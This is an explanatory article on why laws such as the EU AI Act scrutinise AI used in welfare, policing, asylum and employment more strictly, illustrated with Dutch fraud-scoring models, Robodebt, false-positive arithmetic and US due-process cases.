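# Stricter scrutiny of AI in policing, asylum, welfare, health and employment: the reasons, the rules and the evidence

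## What does stricter scrutiny of sensitive AI uses mean?

Stricter scrutiny of sensitive AI uses means that a law or government policy sets extra requirements for AI that helps determine how people fare in fields such as policing, asylum, welfare, health care and employment, and leaves most other AI alone. The requirements vary, but they commonly include testing a system before use, documenting how it works, telling people about it, and keeping a human able to overrule it. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law of this kind. Canada, the US federal government, Colorado, South Korea and the Council of Europe have adopted instruments based on a similar idea, but they differ in the uses they list and the thresholds they set.

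### A claimant, a city and a supplier

Rotterdam's software ranked Imane, a welfare recipient in the city, as "high risk". The software used machine learning, which means it had learned patterns from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. It gave a risk score to each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and officials considered the scores when they chose whom to investigate, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supports reporting projects. Some referrals led only to a check of bank statements or proof of address. Others led to home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found. Some flagged people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

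The laws treat the three parties in this story differently. The consulting firm Accenture built the system, and the city began using it in 2017, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. The AI Act came later. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 3* defines a deployer as an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, and a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Accenture looks like the provider here, but a city that commissions a tool and runs it under its own name also fits that definition, so one body can hold both roles. Imane is the affected person, a term the Act uses but doesn't define. The distinction between provider and deployer matters because a provider can change the system's design, while a deployer controls what happens to someone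 after the system flags them.

The software profiled Imane. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Annex III of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses the same concept. Profiling can be done without AI, and many AI systems do not profile people.

### Deciding and advising

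Officials in Rotterdam, not the software, cut people's benefits. Amsterdam's case shows in more detail how a system can influence an outcome without deciding it.

Amsterdam built a tool called Smart Check and tried it on real welfare applications in 2023. The tool scored each application using 15 data points on topics including housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. A score above 0.56 flagged the application for possible investigation, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains. The city's position was that the algorithm "only advises". According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and an official from another department made the final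 decision.

That is accurate but incomplete. Investigators could demand applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes before anyone made a decision, so even applicants who kept their benefits had gone through an investigation.

For this reason, the main rules cover advice as well as decisions, though they differ on how much a system must contribute to a decision to be covered. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls a decision fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partially automated when the system contributes a score, a summary, a recommendation or one step in a series. Canada's rules apply to both. The US federal test is narrower and requires an output to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects, as quoted by the privacy association IAPP. Colorado's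 new law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system's purpose is on the list, so a provider cannot avoid the strict tier just by adding an official who signs off. The Commission considers a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud high-risk even if a case handler examines every flag, because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

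### When the flag is wrong

A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraudster. In Smart Check's case, it is an applicant marked for investigation when the application did not warrant one. People measure false positives in ways that give opposite impressions.

In the figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of Amsterdam's model, 33% of flagged non-Dutch applicants turned out not to warrant investigation, compared with 40% of flagged Dutch applicants. By this measure, the model was harder on the Dutch. But among applicants who had given no cause for investigation, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch, a measure known as the false positive rate. The two measures give opposite results because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating (about 60% against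 47%, calculated from the published rates), and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The false positive rate is the relevant measure for somebody who has done nothing wrong and wants to know their chance of being flagged.

These figures come from tests and are a poor guide to the ordinary caseload, in which Amsterdam's own staff flagged only around 7% of people. The city later adjusted the model to narrow the gap. In the live pilot, the tool mostly led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the city shelved it in November 2023.

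### Risk, and duties that rise with it

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so both have to be considered. For example, a spam filter that misfiled one message in a hundred would cause frequent but minor harm. A fraud score that wrongly made one claimant in ten thousand lose their benefits would rarely cause harm, but that claimant might be unable to pay the rent. The definition includes no formula for weighing probability against severity.

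A risk tier is a legal class of AI uses with its own set of duties. In the EU, lawmakers estimated the risk in advance for whole classes of use, so a provider mostly looks up which tier its product falls into. This takes less work and is more predictable than judging every system individually, but it puts a carefully tested fraud-scoring system in the same tier as a shoddy one.

The risk-based approach is older than AI law. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers wanted regulators to focus their limited time where it was most needed and to burden industry less elsewhere. The approach then spread to food safety, environmental protection and banking. Drawing on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry describes five tasks for the regulator in any such scheme: identify who or what is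 at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and link those categories to institutions and resources.

The method is easiest to apply in areas like meat inspection, where an inspector can test for salmonella. No comparable test exists for the harm of a wrongly refused visa, and Fry argues that the probability and impact of some AI harms cannot be calculated at all. Lawmakers who put an AI use in a tier are therefore judging whose interests need protection, and the word "risk" can make that judgement look more like a measurement than it is.

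### Area, use case and technology

People often conflate an area, a use case and a technology when they say that the AI Act regulates "AI in welfare" or "AI in policing". Welfare is an area, a field in which lawmakers look for uses that need scrutiny. Scoring claimants for fraud is a use case, a specific task within that area. Machine learning is a technology, one of several that could perform the task.

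In the EU the area does not settle the matter. Annex III, the Act's list, has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services, which include welfare
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area it lists specific uses, and only those can fall in the strict tier. The Commission expects most AI systems in the eight areas to fall outside that tier. Its draft guidelines discuss many examples from benefits offices, some of which appear below.

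| What the AI tool does | Status in the draft guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags applications for possible fraud | High-risk | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal |
| Ranks people waiting for home-care hours | High-risk | The ranking affects access to care |
| Answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
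| Retrieves facts for the official, such as the applicant's age | Listed, but exempt | The tool does not evaluate the facts, and the official must review them |
| Translates an application | Listed, but exempt | Translation does not settle eligibility |
| Indicates which office or official should handle a claim | Not listed | The tool does not assess eligibility |

A program that schedules claimants' appointments or a benefits agency's spam filter would stay outside the list, by the same reasoning as in the last row. The exemption in the middle rows comes from Article 6(3) and is available only to systems that do not profile people.

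The wording of a use case can also exclude things a layperson would expect it to cover. For example, the Commission does not count tax remission as a benefit and so leaves it out of the welfare entry, even though it may matter to a poor household as much as a benefit does.

Similar technology can be treated differently depending on its use. Two of the tools in the table could be the same chatbot, which would be high-risk when it gives legal answers about a claim and exempt when it looks up an age. The Dutch register also lists a tool that calculates the probability of damage from a planned excavation and passes the result to an inspector. Its form closely resembles that of Smart Check, but the welfare entry does not cover it because it assesses excavations. Canada goes furthest in disregarding technique. Its directive covers systems that run on fixed rules as well as AI, provided that they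 replace or assist an official's judgement.

### The ladder of tiers

The AI Act sorts AI uses into four levels of risk and bans practices at the highest level. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. The ninth ban, which covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

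High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal, but before a provider markets one it must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems in the tier below mainly have to be transparent. For example, a chatbot must let people know that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes need a label. All other systems, from spam filters to AI in computer games, face no requirements under these tiers, though other law, such as data protection and anti-discrimination law, still applies to them. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts this bottom group at 85% of all AI systems, an estimate that dates from the drafting of the original proposal.

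The risk levels can overlap. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that a chatbot inside a high-risk system must meet the transparency duties as well as the stricter ones. Uses within a single area, such as policing, can also fall at every level. The Act bans police software that relies solely on profiling to predict that a person will commit a crime. Software that assesses the same risk, but not solely by profiling, is high-risk. A transcription tool that tells callers they are speaking to a machine might need only that notice, and the police force's spam filter has no requirements to meet.

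Other governments use fewer or different levels. The US federal government has replaced several levels with a single category, high-impact AI, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025). Canada has four levels and assigns a system to one based partly on how easily its effects could be reversed.

### The instruments and whom they bind

Canada's directive and the US memorandum are orders from each government to its own departments, so they don't cover a private bank or employer that uses the same software. The other four apply, or can apply, beyond a government's own departments.

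- The EU AI Act is a regulation that binds public and private providers and deployers directly, although its duties for the uses in Annex III start only on 2 December 2027, after a postponement that the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes partly to missing technical standards.
- Canada's rules, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, are binding on about 97 federal institutions.
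- US memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, comes from the White House budget office and directs federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI.
- Colorado's SB 26-189 will bind developers and deployers of tools that materially influence consequential decisions, in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care, from 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the company x.AI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports.
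- The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, and it leaves each of them some choice over how to deal with private companies.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, binds businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it, and has its own category of "high-impact" AI that does not match the American one.

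## Why are these areas singled out?

Lawmakers single out these areas mainly because a wrong decision can take away someone's liberty, home or income, and because that person usually has little power to avoid or challenge the decision. The EU's lawmakers gave their reasons in the AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The table summarizes the main reasons from the text the Council of the European Union adopted.

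| Area | Main reasons in the recitals | Nearby uses that the recitals leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Inaccurate identification can give biased results by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability | Confirming that somebody is who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | A failure can endanger life and health on a large scale | Cybersecurity components |
| Education | Results can set the course of a person's education and career, and may perpetuate past discrimination | None |
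| Employment | Results affect careers and livelihoods and may perpetuate past discrimination; monitoring can undermine privacy | None |
| Public benefits and services | Claimants depend on the benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities | None |
| Credit | Scores determine access to money, housing and electricity, and may perpetuate past discrimination | Detecting financial fraud where EU law provides for it |
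| Policing | Police have far more power than the people they deal with, and their actions can lead to arrest or loss of liberty | Administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities |
| Migration and asylum | Vulnerable people depend on what the authority decides | Verifying travel documents |
| Courts | Bias, errors and opacity threaten fair trials and the rule of law | Anonymising judgments and other office tasks |

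Article 7 of the EU AI Act contains these reasons in a more general form, as eleven criteria that the Commission must consider before it adds a use to the list. According to recital 52, lawmakers based the original list on the same criteria. Four concern the system: its intended purpose, how widely it is used, what data it processes, and how far it acts autonomously or lets a person override it. Three concern the harm: whether the system has already caused any, how intense and widespread it could be, and how reversible it would be. Two concern the people affected: whether they can opt out and how much less power they have than the deployer. The remaining two can count against listing a use: the benefits it brings and the protection that other EU law already gives, excluding claims for damages.

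Article 7 does not weight the criteria, and the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the Commission has some discretion in applying them. But the report rules out listing a use merely because the technology is new or the public is worried.

A good reason for singling out these areas should apply to the uses on the list but not to most of those left off it. None of the usual reasons meets this test on its own.

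### Harm that is grave and hard to undo

Detention, deportation and the loss of subsistence are severe harms, and correcting the decision later doesn't fully undo them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) shows this problem in welfare. New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their benefits, or were about to, without a hearing. The city already offered a full hearing after the cut-off, with back pay for anyone who won, and it then added a written review before it. Justice Brennan wrote for the Court that a full hearing after the cut-off came too late, because a recipient could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The rules required a hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but the Court noted a concession that officials didn't keep to those limits.

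Brennan contrasted the welfare recipient with a blacklisted contractor, a dismissed government employee and a taxpayer denied an exemption. The contrast partly supports the EU's choice to regulate AI more strictly in benefits than in tax, since a taxpayer in a dispute usually has something to live on. However, a mistaken demand for years of back tax could ruin a small trader.

Severe harm is also possible well outside policing and welfare. A failure in a water system or a car's brakes can kill people, and the AI Act covers both, water systems through its list of areas and brakes through product safety law. Severity is therefore a reason for scrutiny, but it does not explain why these particular areas are grouped together. It also fits some listed uses poorly, such as detecting cheating in exams, where the typical harm is much milder than deportation.

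Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, no outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible. The criterion therefore treats a benefit that an agency wrongly stops and restores a week later the same as the removal of a refugee to a dangerous country. Reversibility should help to separate these cases, but the rule prevents it from ranking uses that affect fundamental rights, which are most of the uses on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

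### Power, dependence and vulnerability

*Recital 59* of the EU AI Act describes police use of AI as involving "a significant degree of power imbalance" that may lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. *Recital 60*, on migration and asylum, instead emphasises that the people affected are often vulnerable and are "dependent on the outcome" of what the authorities do.

Power over people does not explain the list well on its own. Tax and customs authorities have a great deal of power, yet recital 59 keeps AI used in their administrative proceedings out of the policing entry. The list also includes a system that monitors water pressure, which gives nobody power over anyone.

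The European Commission's examples for policing suggest a narrower reason, which is that the software produces a judgement about a particular person. The policing entry covers software that scores a detained young person's likelihood of reoffending. It doesn't cover software the same police force might use to forecast where burglaries are likely, provided the forecast isn't linked to identifiable people. Similarly, the Commission treats a border system as high-risk if it flags a named traveller as a migration risk because their drive took unusually long. A system that flags the vehicle for a technical inspection is not high-risk, even if guards then routinely check the passengers, who might notice little difference.

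Dependence on a single provider is a better explanation. An asylum seeker cannot take a claim to a rival asylum office the way a customer can try another shop. This explains why film recommendations are not on the list. But dependence doesn't justify much unless the person could also lose something serious, since the state is the only issuer of fishing licences too. The explanation is also weaker for credit and hiring, where people can usually try other lenders or employers.

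Vulnerability mostly makes the other problems worse. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Goldberg* that a person who has to concentrate on finding food and shelter is less able to challenge the welfare bureaucracy. The people most likely to suffer from an error may therefore be the least likely to get it corrected. However, the Act lists areas, and vulnerability varies from person to person. The visa entry covers an executive applying for a business visa, who may not be vulnerable at all. The list has no entry for companion apps, even though a lonely teenager using one may be very vulnerable. The Act does ban AI that exploits vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

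### Opacity, old discrimination and repeated errors

A claimant who learns only that a model scored them 0.61 has no specific allegation to rebut, whereas one accused of hiding rental income can produce a bank statement. Recital 59 of the EU AI Act mentions the difficulty suspects have in getting meaningful information about how a system works, and then in challenging its results in court.

Many opaque systems, however, just recommend songs or filter photographs, and no one needs to contest the results. Opacity becomes a serious problem where the law gives people a right to defend themselves or appeal, because it can make that right useless. This concern clearly applies to policing, courts, asylum and benefits, but it isn't specific to AI, since it would also apply to a secret paper checklist.

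Past discrimination can enter a system through its data. Imagine two districts with identical rates of offending. The police patrol one twice as heavily and record twice as many offences there. A model that learns from these records will rate that district as twice as risky. If the force responds by sending more patrols there, next year's records will make the difference look even larger. Recital 67 in the text from the Council of the European Union describes this as a feedback loop that providers should pay attention to. Yet the Commission places forecasts of this kind outside the policing entry, as long as they don't profile individuals. The recitals on education, employment and credit also warn about historical discrimination, and the list matches that concern more closely in those areas.

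Scale is the other concern, because software can repeat one error across a whole caseload. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the probability of harm depends on what one counts. If a system wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000, the risk to each applicant looks small, but an authority making 200,000 decisions a year should expect about 20 wrongful refusals and is almost certain to make at least one. The paper's own example of small harms adding up is social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, so scale gives at least as much reason to regulate social media as to regulate asylum decisions.

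Software errors also tend to affect the same people. If a fraud model misreads irregular wages, it may flag every seasonal worker in the country and flag them again the next month. A second check by the same model would not help them.

### How the reasons fit together

One simple way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

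Here P(E) is the probability of an event and s(E) is the severity of its harm. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of a harm of size 1 is as risky as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a harm of size 1,000, because both give 0.1.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act is instead "severity-first". In their reading, lawmakers begin with uses that could do grave harm, and probability comes in afterwards, for instance when a provider shows under the Article 6(3) filter that its system poses no significant risk. A rare but terrible outcome can therefore put a use on the list even if the use's expected risk is modest.

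This reading explains the list better than any single reason does. A use is considered for the list because it could cause severe harm, and dependence, vulnerability and opacity make that harm more likely to go uncorrected. Policing, asylum and subsistence benefits have nearly all of these features, so the case for scrutiny is strongest there. Failures in water supply could severely harm many people, but the other features are mostly absent. It is on the list for physical safety, which has little to do with an official's power over a claimant.

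Difficulties in measuring risk also help to explain why lawmakers decided in advance which areas to regulate more strictly. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment that it could not put a monetary value on harm to fundamental rights, although Gasiola and colleagues think people can still rank such harms, as courts do when they weigh one right against another. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever way of measuring risk suits it. For example, a provider could collect very little data about harm, observe none, and report a probability of zero. A list written by lawmakers leaves less room for this, though the Article 6(3) filter still allows some of it.

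### An older test: *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Long before machine learning, American judges had to decide which government decisions needed stronger procedures. One case involved George Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. He objected in writing, but his benefits stopped without an oral hearing, and he sued.

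Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should generally weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive somebody of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require

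FindLaw's *Mathews v. Eldridge* records that Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, so a wrongful cut-off would usually do less damage. He thought specialists' medical reports were a more reliable basis for a decision than the judgements of credibility common in welfare cases. He also worried that the cost of hearings might come "out of the pockets of the deserving", since welfare budgets are limited.

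Powell acknowledged that a claimant could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, but pointed out that successful claimants received full back pay. But back pay does not necessarily recover a lost home. Brennan noted in his dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that creditors had repossessed the family's furniture, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

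The first factor resembles the EU's concern with severity and dependence. The second is more demanding than anything in Article 7(2) because it requires an estimate of how much an extra safeguard would help. Sign-off by an official who never disagrees with the software would add almost no protection. The third includes the cost of safeguards, which the Article 7(2) criteria omit, although Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act as a whole takes it into account.

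The American test can distinguish between two benefits that the EU treats alike. The Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare but not before they stopped disability benefits, whereas a single entry in the EU list covers AI that determines eligibility for either. Like the EU list, though, the American test sets rules by category rather than case by case. Powell wrote that procedures should reflect the risk of error in the general run of cases.

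A badly designed AI system could remove the features that made him trust the disability procedure. Doctors had examined the claimant in person, the claimant's representative could read everything the agency relied on, and the agency explained its tentative conclusion before it stopped the money. If an agency replaced this procedure with a score that nobody could explain, the second factor would weigh much more strongly in favour of extra safeguards.

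### Why most flagged people can be honest

The risk of error is easy to underestimate when a system looks for something rare. Suppose an agency runs a fraud tool on 1,000,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. The tool catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
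| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people flagged, 49,500 are honest, or about 85%. This happens because there are 99 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent. In general, if p is the share of claimants committing fraud, c the share of fraud that the tool catches and f the share of honest people it wrongly flags, then:

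Honest share of flags = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

If 10% of claimants were committing fraud, a third of the same tool's flags would be wrong. With fraud at 1%, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% to make half of its flags correct.

The supplier could truthfully advertise this tool as 95% accurate, since it classifies 949,500 of the million claimants correctly. But a tool that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate and useless. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad guide to what happens to the people the tool flags.

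The tool might still be worth using. About 15% of flagged claimants are committing fraud, compared with 1% of claimants picked at random, so investigators who follow the flags will find fraud about 15 times as often. The harm to the 49,500 honest people who are flagged depends on what the agency does next. They may never know about the flag if an official glances at the file and closes it, but they lose their income if the agency suspends payments before investigating.

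This arithmetic supports close scrutiny of searches for rare wrongdoing, such as benefit fraud or terrorism, more than scrutiny of whole areas. It has little to do with ranking job applicants, and it applies equally to banks looking for fraudulent transactions, which recital 58 partly leaves out. In some listed uses, missed cases are the greater worry. For example, the European Commission includes tools that assess a person's risk of domestic violence because a flawed assessment can leave a victim without protection.

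### Officials make mistakes too

One objection to stricter scrutiny is that officials also make mistakes and discriminate, often without recording how they reached a decision, so it would be odd to hold software to a standard that the people it assists have never met.

The figures in *Mathews* show that human error was substantial but hard to measure. Reviewers reversed 58.6% of the denials that claimants appealed after a first reconsideration. The reversal rate was 12.2% across all denials, and 3.3% without reversals at the reconsideration stage, which took a median of two months. Powell treated all three figures with caution, because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage and a reversal did not always mean that the first official had been wrong. The figures also exclude errors against people who never appealed.

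The objection is right that errors alone are no reason to reject a system. Officials using the tool should be compared with officials working without it. If fewer people wrongly lose their welfare benefits when the tool is used, it is an improvement even if it sometimes fails. EU lawmakers partly accept this. They include a system's benefits among the factors to consider in Article 7(2) of the AI Act, and warn in recital 58 against hampering innovation in public administration.

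The software should still be scrutinized. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* are both about human decisions, and courts imposed duties on officials because officials make mistakes. Similar duties, adapted to how software fails, should apply when it takes over part of an official's work. A biased model can affect every caseload at once, whereas a prejudiced official affects one, and a colleague may disagree. But an agency can also test one model on thousands of past cases and correct it everywhere, which it cannot easily do with 500 officials.

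Human discrimination can also become machine discrimination, because a model trained on officials' past decisions learns from their prejudices as well as their expertise. Amsterdam, for example, admitted that its fraud labels were open to subjective interpretation. If such labels are skewed, a model can reproduce them accurately and still be unfair.

The objection is strongest against laws that scrutinise AI but ignore a worse manual process. An agency might keep the manual process just to avoid the paperwork required for AI. That is a reason to examine both, and perhaps to compare them before the AI system is put into use.

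### Would a perfectly accurate system need scrutiny?

Even if a system never made a mistake, someone would have to test it to find that out, and keep testing as the population and the rules changed. But if its accuracy were beyond doubt, several reasons for scrutiny would disappear. There would be no false positives and no errors to repeat across a caseload. Powell's second factor would be zero, because a hearing could not reduce a risk of error that did not exist, and the government would win nearly every case under his test.

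Some reasons for stricter scrutiny would remain even if the systems became more accurate. Recital 59 lists surveillance among the harms of police AI, and recital 57 says that monitoring workers can undermine their privacy. More accurate monitoring can make the intrusion worse, since an employer that knows exactly how long each worker spends in the toilet intrudes more than one that guesses. For courts, recital 61 says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", and it makes no exception for software that outperforms judges.

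The right to be heard also does more than prevent mistakes. In *Mathews*, Powell called the chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner" fundamental. Under his three factors, a hearing's value lies mostly in the errors it prevents, so the opinion does not fully explain why the right is fundamental. One explanation is that a hearing lets people answer an accusation, learn the reasons for a decision and ask for leniency, all of which can matter even to someone who is guilty.

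Perfect accuracy is also hard to define for many listed uses. An official can check whether a claimant is 67 years old, but there is often no correct answer to check when judging whether an asylum seeker's story is credible, so "accuracy" may mean only agreement with earlier officials. A system that predicts which visa applicants will overstay raises a further problem, because it counts against people something they have not done. Even a perfectly calibrated score does not solve this. If 100 applicants each have a 70% chance of overstaying, about 30 of them would have left on time. The Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling reflects the same concern, and the European Commission treats risk scores for detained or convicted people differently because verifiable facts already link them to a crime.

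These reasons are stronger for some decisions than for others. The case for a hearing is weak when a decision depends on simple facts, such as age or residence, if the system is accurate. An honest claimant might well prefer an instant, correct decision about her pension to a hearing that takes a year. The case is much stronger when a decision depends on someone's credibility, their predicted behaviour or how much mercy they deserve.

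Under recital 63 of the AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. Other EU and national law still governs tools such as polygraphs, so a lie detector for border interviews could meet every requirement of the Act and border guards might still have no legal right to use it.

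## What has gone wrong in welfare, policing and asylum?

Officials relying on software have demanded money that people did not owe, stopped benefits over trivial mistakes and arrested innocent people. The software was rarely the only cause. In the two largest scandals, in the Netherlands and Australia, government policy caused most of the harm, and the Australian scheme used no machine learning. There is less evidence from asylum and border control, partly because public bodies have kept test results secret or done little testing.

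| System | How it worked | Where the main fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit model | Scored applications using patterns from past ones | A ruinous recovery policy, which the model aimed more often at non-Dutch parents |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Analysed government data for signs of fraud | Legislation that left people unable to check the system |
| Robodebt, Australia | Applied a fixed averaging rule | The rule itself, which was unlawful |
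| Swedish parental benefit model | Scored applications with machine learning | The model, and the agency's weak test for bias |
| Police face recognition | Searched photographs for similar faces | Police who treated a possible match as proof, and uneven error rates |
| COMPAS, United States | Scored defendants' risk of reoffending | Disputed, because two measures of fairness conflict |
| UK visa-streaming tool | Rated applicants red, amber or green | The use of nationality |
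| iBorderCtrl, EU | Looked for signs of lying in travellers' faces | Unknown, because the results are largely secret |
| UK asylum summaries | Summarised interviews with a language model | Faulty summaries and very little checking |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for some poor families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to repay a surplus. The tax authorities run the scheme, and in 2013 they adopted a model to pick out applications likely to contain mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

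The model's developers compared past applications that had turned out to be correct with ones that had not. The model used several dozen risk factors, each of which could add points to an application's score. One was not having Dutch citizenship. The system automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who received no explanation of the score. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone.

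What happened next depended on policy. If a parent had forgotten to sign the childcare contract or paid their own contribution late, the Dutch authorities could reclaim everything they had paid the family. For example, if a family had received €15,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share, the authorities could demand the full €15,000. Under a proportionate rule, they might have reclaimed a few hundred euros.

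Under a second rule, the authorities automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against any parent they had labelled a fraudster who had received over €10,000 in a year or owed over €3,000. Those parents could no longer repay in instalments. Poor families often faced the largest demands because they had received the largest benefits. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave them a reason to reclaim money even when an accusation was weak.

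By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Some families had lost their homes. Four government advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, but the public learned of the scandal only in 2018. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

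Amnesty International describes the model as a small part of the scandal, and the facts support that. If the authorities had selected applications at random, they would still have ruined parents over missing signatures. The model made non-Dutch parents more likely to be among them. The Dutch government denied that checking for citizenship meant using nationality as a risk factor, but a score that depends on whether someone is Dutch depends on nationality.

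Officials also discriminated without using the model, and a fairer model would not have prevented this. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

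### The SyRI judgment

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a separate Dutch tool for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Civil society groups challenged it in court before the childcare scandal brought down the government. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

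The judges' main concern was that nobody outside the government could see how the system worked or check it. The authorities also used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods, so residents could attract suspicion partly because of where they lived. This created a substantial risk of discrimination, according to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, had made a similar argument in a brief to the court, which ordered the government to stop using SyRI.

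The SyRI ruling was about the legislation, so it did not depend on proof that the system had wrongly flagged a particular person. This matters because people can rarely prove that a secret system has harmed them. But the ruling did not end fraud scoring in the Netherlands, and Amsterdam tried out another system, Smart Check, three years later.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services built Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The scheme used arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had told the welfare agency. If the averaged income was higher, the scheme raised a debt.

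The rule gave false results for anyone whose income varied. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stop working and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The rule would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. An expert who reported to the royal commission into the scheme found the practice "completely flawed" and noted on Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

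The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

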